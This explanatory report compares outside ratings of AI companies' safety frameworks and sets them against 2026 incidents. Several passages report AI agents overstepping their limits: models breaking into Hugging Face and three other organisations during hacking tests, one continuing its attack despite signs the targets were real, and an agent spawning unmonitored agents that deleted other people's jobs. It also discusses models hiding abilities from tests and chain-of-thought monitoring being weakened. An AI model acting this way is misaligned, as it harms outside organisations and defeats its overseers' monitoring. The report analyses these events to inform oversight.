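Numbers were also rare in capability thresholds, and eight companies scored 10 per cent or less for including them. OpenAI was an exception. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement if it makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. xAI defined the misuse it wanted to prevent as causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No company said what probability of such an event it would accept.

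The scores for safeguards varied widely. Amazon, which named its encryption standards, got 74 per cent for protecting its models against theft, while xAI and Naver got zero. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

### What the scores leave out

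SaferAI scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company with excellent private procedures but a short framework would score badly. A company could also score well and then break its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

SaferAI's scale describes a perfect score as exemplary "implementation", which makes it easy to forget that the ratings are based on companies' published frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered the ratings that July, explained 100 per cent as meaning that a company had carried out its safeguards in exemplary fashion, but the researchers could not have checked that from the frameworks.

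The scores also do not measure whether a commitment is any good. A company can earn credit for a clear threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an outside auditor who lacks the necessary expertise.

SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third, and the team discloses this. The team may have favoured G42, or G42 may have scored well because a company advised by SaferAI would naturally include what SaferAI looks for. G42 got 90 per cent for its risk committee and 90 per cent for its yearly external audits. The team's reasoning is public, so readers can check whether those scores are too generous.

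The larger problem now is age. The team assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and several companies have since rewritten their frameworks in ways that would probably change their scores:

- Anthropic had received 50 per cent for its policy on halting development, which it has since weakened. Against that, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a section on external review of its risk reports, including how it selects reviewers and what access they get. The outside audits in the old version covered only whether the company had followed its procedures.
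- Google DeepMind lost marks for having a single critical level for most risks, with no earlier stage. It added an earlier stage in April 2026.
- Meta had also received 50 per cent for its commitment to stop development, which it has weakened too. It now gives example refusal rates for its safeguards, however, and in 2025 no company scored above 10 per cent for that kind of figure.
- xAI's June 2026 framework names biological and chemical weapons but gives no scenario for them, so the company may have lost its strongest point.

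SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Anyone who needs a current ranking should use those, and treat the 2025 scores as a baseline.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their written policies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, press reports and a survey of the companies. Seven independent experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in their areas of expertise.

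The experts could weight each indicator as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six results to get an overall score on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
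| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The numeric scores are more informative than the letter grades, which exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI's C is 0.02 points short of a C+, and the index's text lists it as a C+ in one place.

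The risk assessment area covers the tests companies run on their leading models. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, experiments on human uplift, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. OpenAI narrowly came first in this area because it tested for more kinds of risk and used a wider range of outside testers. One expert praised Anthropic's tests for automated research and for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Another expert found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, which included nothing on AI research.

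The experts found three weaknesses even among the leaders. No company had run a human uplift experiment with the flagship model that the index assessed. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, partly because developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers. Companies also disclosed little about the risks of using models internally before release. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to internal use, and it said that this testing had finished "after some period of broad internal use".

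The missing uplift experiments are the largest gap in the evidence. Several companies define their thresholds for biological weapons by how much a model would help a novice. Without an experiment on the model itself, they have to infer this from other evidence, such as the model's answers to test questions.

Some of the experts' comments seem wrong. One complained that companies offered "no discussion of how risks are chosen", but OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their criteria. Another described Meta's thresholds as "undisclosed", but Meta's framework states the test scores at which the company raises a model's risk rating. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far comments like these affected the averages or how much the experts disagreed.

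A company's index score also depends partly on things that have little to do with the quality of its risk disclosure. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The five companies that returned the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but the survey also let respondents supply evidence that wasn't public. Z.ai answered the survey and scored a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

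The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume official documents are truthful. Its grades therefore mostly reflect how companies describe their own conduct, though they still capture conduct better than SaferAI's scores do.

### Why rankings disagree

SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch, a site that rates AI companies on safety, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. Stelling and colleagues explain that they read only the frameworks, whereas other assessors also count material such as model cards and published safety research. SaferAI therefore gives Google DeepMind no credit for that work, though other assessors do.

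SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents. It later narrowed the scope to frameworks because a framework is a standing commitment, while a model card or research paper may describe something a company did once. Larger companies also publish more, which could give them an advantage unrelated to the strength of their commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's grades show how much the choice of documents can matter. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all six areas, but the gap is smallest for safety frameworks (C against C-) and largest for information sharing (B- against D+). An assessor who looked only at frameworks would see two similar companies and miss Google DeepMind's clear lead in the other areas.

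Scores also depend on wording. SaferAI gave Meta 75 per cent for describing the outcomes it considers unacceptable, such as "widespread economic damage" from scams. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent because it referred to "severe harm" without defining it. Google DeepMind also wrote that its safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary", which commits it to very little. There is good reason to penalise such phrases when the aim is to hold a company to its word, but less reason when the aim is to find out which company is more careful in practice, since a careful company might keep its options open and still do the safety work.

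Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study is also tiny, at about 0.75 points when the four group scores are averaged. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising Google DeepMind from 25 to 50 per cent on two of them would close the gap. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much, so it makes more sense to treat the two companies as tied.

Assessors can use the same criteria and still rank companies differently. The Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks using indicators developed by SaferAI, but its own experts did the scoring and, unlike SaferAI, put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. The experts had newer versions of both frameworks and could choose their own weights, and either difference could explain the change in ranking.

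An overall score can also hide how a developer did on the part a reader cares about. In SaferAI's study, xAI came second for risk modelling and last for treating risks. Its 2025 framework contained useful concrete scenarios but almost nothing on how xAI would prevent them.

### Counting test results in China

Most Chinese developers don't appear in SaferAI's study, because they have no framework to score. SemiAnalysis used a simpler measure, the number of their models with published safety results. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It found results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine, or 1.1 per cent, had results by launch day.

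A release counted only if SemiAnalysis could match a specific result to a named model. The result could concern harmful output, privacy, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) or dangerous abilities. General statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe did not count. For example, DeepSeek says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), but this describes a policy that an outsider can't use to check any particular model.

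The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release. The total includes 116 research models as well as 741 intended for products, and SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's results towards its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in eight sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest would score 12.5 per cent, while a company that released only the largest size, with the same tests, would score 100 per cent. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking the nine companies by their percentages because the companies name and divide their models differently.

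The count also can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for the United States. Leading American developers publish system cards for some major launches, but they also release smaller models and minor updates, which nobody has counted in the same way. A fair comparison would use the same definition for both countries and perhaps include only each company's most capable models.

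SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, a finding that doesn't depend on the total. Companies may have done such tests privately. The Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai an F for risk assessment, though its experts praised Alibaba Cloud for being open about its models' misaligned behaviour.

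Openness about other subjects is a poor substitute for disclosing expected harms. Stanford University also publishes a transparency index for AI developers, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* examines, among other things, how clearly DeepSeek explains where its training data came from. A company could explain that fully without telling the public whether its model could help someone attack a power grid.

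### The charge of unreasonable confidence

All these assessors give credit for what a framework or a test contains. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that the bigger problem is what the frameworks assume. All three are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the views in the paper are their own, not the institute's. They discuss five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

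They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible person would avoid the mines they could detect, try to get better at detecting them, and take precautions against the ones they still couldn't detect. In their view, the frameworks attempt the first, some do a little of the second, and the third is largely missing.

The companies list the dangers they can foresee and set a threshold for each, but the total risk also includes dangers that nobody has listed. As an invented example, suppose a company identifies five ways its model could cause a catastrophe, each with a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, for a total of about 0.5 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the company has missed a danger, and that danger would have a 5 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, that adds another 0.5 per cent, so eliminating all five listed risks would remove only about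 half the total.

Collman and colleagues criticize Anthropic's reason for leaving highly persuasive AI out of the commitments in its March 2025 policy. Anthropic said it did not yet understand such AI well enough to include it, but it also promised to make a "compelling case" that it had not left out any threat model with a substantial amount of risk. Collman and colleagues say that Anthropic could have justified leaving persuasion out by estimating that the risk was low, but not by saying that it didn't understand it.

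The paper also argues that a model that fails a test may still have the ability, because the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out or the model may have hidden it. A test result therefore shows the minimum a model can do, but the frameworks tend to treat it as the maximum. To show this, the paper adds missing words to the companies' sentences. For example, it adds "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that a set of safeguards "is appropriate" for its current models.

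A model that becomes good enough at reasoning to cross the threshold for one dangerous ability may also have crossed others that are not on the company's list, and safeguards designed for the first ability might do nothing about the rest.

The writers want companies to publish numbers for the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the chance that tests miss something, and the risk they are willing to accept, and to explain each one. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level at which it would halt. They expect critics to attack the companies' numbers, which they regard as the purpose of publishing them.

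SaferAI's scores support part of this, since every company got 10 per cent or less for having a process to find new kinds of risk. The documents have improved since the essay. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allows for misalignment the company hasn't discovered, and Meta now looks for failures in its own testing and monitoring, which could warn of dangers it hasn't imagined. Neither company has published an estimate of the total risk.

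The word "confidence" is more debatable, because a company might leave out probabilities when it has little confidence in any number it could give. The paper's better argument is that a company that goes on building more capable models is acting as if the risk it can't estimate is acceptable, whether or not it feels confident. The paper also raises the suspicion that companies avoid honest estimates because these would frighten investors and governments. That is possible, but the paper presents how much is deliberate, and how much is habit or honest error, as a guess.

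#### Is nuclear power a fair standard?

The usual defense of low scores is that AI risk management is new. Nuclear engineers and aircraft designers developed their standards over decades, often by studying accidents, and they understand how their machines work. Stelling and colleagues partly accept this defense, calling their criteria aspirational and saying that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

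Collman and his co-authors accept the history too. Companies mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt, and society survived the delay because even a terrible crash kills a limited number of people. But Collman and his co-authors think AI could kill everyone, leaving no one to learn from the mistake. Their argument applies to any large, irreversible harm, so it doesn't depend on their view that extinction is very likely, though it gets weaker as the worst plausible outcome gets smaller.

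SaferAI scored an imaginary company that combines the best practices AI companies have already written into their frameworks. The results help identify where inexperience could excuse a low score. For risk analysis, the imaginary company reaches only 39 per cent. Nobody in the industry has a good method for this, so inexperience is a reasonable excuse. For governance, it reaches 75 per cent, while the median company scores 20 per cent. Appointing a risk officer, setting up an internal audit and giving the board a risk committee require no new science, yet eight of the twelve companies scored zero for a risk officer and seven scored zero for internal audit.

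## What later events show about the published assessments

Outside assessors mostly grade what companies write. Readers can also compare an assessment with later events. For each event, they can check whether the company had published a similar scenario, how it had rated the risk, who disclosed the event, and how long disclosure took. Several events in 2026 allow this comparison, including a long failure in one of Anthropic's main safeguards and a series of break-ins by AI agents during tests.

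### The gap in Anthropic's biological filters

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its real-time filters against help with biological weapons had not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing alerted reviewers to suspicious conversations.

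Anthropic published its first risk report in February, while the gap was still open. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and described who could use its models without the filters. It mentioned a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, people with US security clearances who use a government version of Claude, and a few hundred others. The public text of this passage, which is partly redacted, doesn't mention contractors, and Anthropic now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The contractors outnumbered the exemptions Anthropic had counted by nearly five to one, not counting the government version, which has no fixed limit on users.

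Anthropic had also said it manually vetted exempt users. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic now says many of them had no screening that would have stopped even the less capable attackers it worries about. It thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

Anthropic also trains its models to refuse harmful requests, which would have prevented some misuse. But in February it wrote that widely known techniques could get around the refusals of most AI models that lack such filters. It considered an attacker using one of these techniques to be the most likely form of the threat, and a very significant threat without its safeguards. The February rating therefore depended heavily on filters that didn't apply to 50,000 people.

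In August, Anthropic changed its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", again without a number.

#### The search for misuse

Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

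This is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that a red-teaming job would have given an attacker the access they needed, but staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 19 of the 378 had been genuine attempts, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in five.

Anthropic is also reassured that most of the conversations were short. In February it argued that amateurs would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, though it admitted it couldn't be confident about this. thezvi thinks a single conversation could help a lot, because someone may be stuck on only one or two steps. If he is right, short conversations are much less reassuring.

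Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse of Claude among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO reports that unnamed actors attempted research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case it describes. It would have been much less likely to do so on the contractor platforms, where the filters left no record.

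Even so, Anthropic's view that the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk seems reasonable. Few people want to build such weapons, and fewer still would take a contracting job to do so. The greater worry is that other safeguards may also have gaps. Anthropic itself says there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic had described the danger in advance, but not this way it could arise, and later judged that it had rated the risk too low. It disclosed the failure itself, about four months after closing the gap and fifteen months after it opened.

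### Other failures disclosed in August

Anthropic also disclosed failures that affect the evidence for its sabotage ratings. It reads a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, and it tries not to reward or penalise that text in training because the model might learn to hide its reasoning. According to figures quoted by thezvi, Anthropic accidentally did so in 0.2 per cent of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1 per cent for Mythos Preview. He says Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. That weakens one of the main ways to check the "very low" rating Anthropic gave the model in April.

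In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without monitoring, and one of them deleted many jobs belonging to other people. Staff found out because of the deletions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

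The February sabotage rating relied partly on monitoring of internal use. Anthropic says its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the most sensitive computers. A lack of recorded sabotage is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be with complete records.

### Break-ins by AI agents

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible and had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributed the incident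 mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* gives the dates as 9 to 13 July, based on Hugging Face's later analysis, while other accounts start on 11 July. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible.

In a letter of 2 September, the office of US Representative Casar noted that an OpenAI team had seen the models communicating without authorisation as early as late May. According to OpenAI's own report, nobody escalated the finding. An outsider reading the company's frameworks in June could not have known that staff had already seen this behaviour.

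OpenAI had published something about this kind of danger, but no scenario that resembled the attack. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework had not tracked models' ability to carry out harmful actions on their own. Its compliance framework covers models that evade monitoring, but the tiers it uses for them are mostly exploratory. Neither document gives a probability for an attack on an outside company during testing, so neither contains an estimate that the attack could prove wrong. But the attack does show that models' ability to act harmfully on their own deserved closer attention than the Preparedness Framework gave it.

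#### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents were in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, told the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

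Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Mythos 5 reasoned its way to the false conclusion that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish that newer models behave better.

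In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, it attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way towards convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic said it had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so readers could have known about them. However, none of the eight sabotage pathways in the February report involves a model attacking an unrelated company during a test.

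The August risk report still has no chapter or rating for cyber offence, which Anthropic covers in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. These incidents contributed to the report's higher misalignment rating, which was its main response to them, so a reader who looked only for a cyber rating would have missed it.

Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. He said the company's reply to his first letter had not answered this.

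#### Two events that outsiders reported

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. Between 25 and 28 July, models took unauthorised action against real targets in 10 of 122 runs (8 per cent) of one exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The 8 per cent rate is not an estimate of how often the models would do this in ordinary use, where they have more safeguards and usually aren't trying to hack anything.

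In April, Bloomberg was the first to report a different failure, in which a small group gained access to Mythos Preview through a system for outside vendors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. This appears to be the incident that Anthropic described more fully in August, in which a few contractors used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two weeks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took customer data or the model's weights.

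### How long disclosure took

| Event | When it happened | Who made it public, and when | Time to first disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological filters off for contractors | May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic, 14 August 2026 | About fifteen months from the start |
| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July 2026, by Hugging Face's dating | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI identified its models on 21 July | Seven days from the start; twelve until OpenAI was named |
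| Claude models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 30 July | Three to four months from the earliest incident |
| Models act against real targets in a UK government test | 25 to 28 July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | Ten days from the start |
| Contractors gain unauthorised access to Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Bloomberg, April; fuller account from Anthropic, 14 August | Weeks |

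The public learned about an event within days or weeks if someone outside the developer had noticed it. The two events that only Anthropic could reveal took months to become public. Five events are too few to prove a pattern, but I would expect this difference because outside victims and testers have their own reasons to speak.

The delays also have different causes. Anthropic didn't know about the break-ins until late July and then published within a week, so better monitoring could have shortened that delay. It closed the filter gap in April but didn't tell the public until its next risk report in August. A rule requiring prompt publication would have helped more in that case, because the legal deadlines for reporting incidents mostly apply to confidential reports to governments.

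### What the events say about the ratings

None of these events came close to a catastrophe as Anthropic or OpenAI defines one, so they don't show that a low rating for catastrophic risk was wrong. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. If that figure is correct, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.9 per cent. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the chance is still 99 per cent, so a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of which figure is correct.

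Smaller failures are much better evidence about the safeguards on which a rating depends. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has 20 separate safeguards and believes each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden gap. The chance of at least one gap would then be about 18 per cent. If the chance for each safeguard were 10 per cent, the chance of at least one gap would be about 88 per cent. Finding a gap therefore favours the more pessimistic estimate by nearly five to one, even if the gap did no harm.

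By this reasoning, Anthropic was right to raise its February rating retrospectively. The break-ins also exposed a gap in Anthropic's earlier work on monitoring, which the company acknowledged had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

#### Credit for disclosure

A company that looks hard for failures and publishes them can seem less safe than one that does neither. If two companies each have ten failures, and one finds and publishes eight while the other publishes one, the more open company will look eight times worse. The filter gap therefore can't show that Anthropic's safeguards are worse than its competitors'. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

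Disclosure can also help other companies find their own problems. If OpenAI had not admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, the three organisations that Claude broke into might never have learned about the break-ins.

thezvi came away from the August report with a somewhat better opinion of Anthropic. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected the company to reveal so many. But his view depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst ones, and the company describes the published failures only as a "representative sample".

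The report omits at least one incident. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review a draft for omissions. The model wrote that the draft was largely faithful, but criticised the complete redaction of an incident that it described as among the most informative about alignment. It wrote that Anthropic could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair but still withheld the incident. A review by the company's own model isn't independent, but readers learned from this one that something important was missing.

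### Commitments kept and broken

Events can also show whether companies kept their promises, and this evidence is often clearer than the evidence about risk. For example, xAI broke its promise by releasing Grok 4 without a model card, and anyone could see that the card was missing.

OpenAI's record after the Hugging Face attack is better, though incomplete. In July, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, alongside reports by two independent firms. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. The company had also promised to take its completed review to two internal safety bodies. Outsiders can't check whether it kept that promise unless the company or those bodies report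 on it.

Anthropic had said it would publish a risk report every three to six months, and the second came about six months after the first. On 30 July, it said it was talking to METR about an independent review of the three break-ins, and a month later it was still planning that review. Anthropic had set no deadline, so it didn't break a promise, but without the review, the company's own account remained the main source for what had happened.

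Anthropic's revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is a less clear case. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its models might give relevant groups significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. On a plain reading, the models might have met the old threshold, which applied to models that could "significantly help" such groups.

A company can have good reasons to change a threshold, such as wording too vague to apply. But a promise to act when a model reaches a certain level loses much of its value if the company can change the level as the model approaches it. thezvi now expects AI companies to revise a threshold when a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, and to take precautions with a model that seems dangerous but hasn't technically crossed one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions, but he would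 like them to honour their thresholds even when that seems unnecessary, because people rushing to release a product are likely to find excuses.

### Private planning for a major incident

In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately discussing what would happen after a major AI disaster. According to NDTV's summary, they were thinking mainly about a cyberattack that disrupts banks, the internet, electricity or water. Several industry insiders believed a major incident could happen within six to twelve months. The possible causes included a group of agents escaping from an internal test and someone finding a new way to misuse an existing model.

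These scenarios overlap with the published documents, but according to Axios, the private discussions deal largely with how the public and politicians would react. The companies don't expect new regulation under current conditions, but they want to influence the laws that politicians might consider after a disaster.

A company can plan for an event without expecting it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that its teams work through various scenarios and that these "are not treated as inevitable". The insiders' estimate is also not any company's official forecast, and Axios doesn't give a probability.

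The estimate also does not necessarily conflict with Anthropic's low ratings. An attack that cut off a city's water for a week would be a major incident, but would probably fall short of the global destabilisation in Anthropic's definition of catastrophe. Someone who saw a 50 per cent chance of a major incident within a year, but thought only one such incident in 500 would lead to a catastrophe, could put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent.

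The published documents don't estimate the chance of smaller but much more likely disasters. Executives may have their own estimates of the chance of an attack on banks or power supplies in the next year. If they published these, the public could compare them with later events far more easily than a rating of "low".

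## Whether self-reported assessments can support public oversight

Most of what the public knows about catastrophic risk from AI comes from the companies that build the models. These companies choose the tests, rate the results and decide what to publish. People disagree about how much public oversight can rely on such reports. Governments have also let banks, aircraft makers and factories assess themselves, and those cases provide some evidence.

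### What each side claims

One argument for self-reports is that only the developer can run an unreleased model without its safeguards, read its training records and see how staff use it. Any outside assessment therefore has to start with information or access that the company provides.

Writing a public report may also change how a company behaves, even if few outsiders read it. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic, where he led the work on the February 2026 version of the company's policy. When colleagues considered changing the filters against weapons misuse, he recalls, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update. He also thinks the policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, though in both cases he is judging his own project.

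Supporters of California's SB 53 add that when companies disclose their promises, the state can enforce them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that considers the law far too weak to apply nationwide, accepts this point. It objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also argues that a company could lawfully publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. SaferAI's scores point to a similar gap in the voluntary frameworks, which don't promise that outside evaluators can work without interference.

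Other critics think the companies exaggerate the dangers. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to win regulation that would favour the company. Warnings can also work as advertising, because a company that calls its own product dangerous makes it sound powerful.

Both complaints could be right, even though they seem to conflict. A general warning about AI does a company little harm and may impress investors, whereas a finding that its newest model has crossed a threshold can delay a launch. A reader might therefore expect companies to exaggerate risks in speeches and essays and understate them in the ratings of particular models.

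### How self-reporting can fail

A company that rates its own risk also bears the consequences of the rating. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or a slowdown. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. If incentives were distorting a company's ratings, its errors would mostly understate the risk and would grow with the amount at stake, whereas honest mistakes would overstate the risk about as often as they understated it. Anthropic later corrected its February rating for biological and chemical weapons upwards, but a single correction can't show a pattern.

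A company can also mislead people with true results by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose a model passes three of ten versions of a test for a dangerous ability, and the company publishes only the results from two versions it failed. Those results are accurate but hide the ability. Someone with access to the unpublished results could detect this. When METR read private material behind Anthropic's sabotage report, some of it was more reassuring than the public text, which is the opposite of what selective publication would produce.

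A developer that publishes its failures can look worse than a rival that stays silent about the same ones. If this discouraged candour, companies would publish shorter or vaguer reports after a frank one attracted criticism. Karnofsky hopes for the opposite, because he expects observers to compare companies' risk reports and a good report from Anthropic to put pressure on the others. In spring 2026, GovAI noted that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

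Finally, a company can rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient. It may be doing this if the changes come as a model approaches a threshold and mostly loosen the rules. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment shows how hard these signs can be to interpret.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise had implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

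The promise had always included an exception. GovAI explains that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had turned out to be much less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

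Anthropic had also hoped that governments and other companies would act when a model reached a threshold. Instead, it says, governments turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. It also says that some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models may be impossible for one company to build, citing a RAND report which says that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He thought the company could meet its own requirements only by pausing, perhaps for years, or taking an equally drastic step.

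Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Karnofsky also thinks a company will find it easier to be honest about a risk if an honest answer doesn't automatically force it to stop work. The old policy required Anthropic to show that it had met a standard, whereas the new risk reports are supposed to describe the risk, whatever it is.

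Critics saw the revision as a broken promise. One commenter on the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* posted to the forum LessWrong wrote that a company has not committed to pausing if it can "simply change the commitment any time". Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, and who had relied on it. A third commenter defended the earlier policy, arguing that it had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the policy could later be revised was a separate matter.

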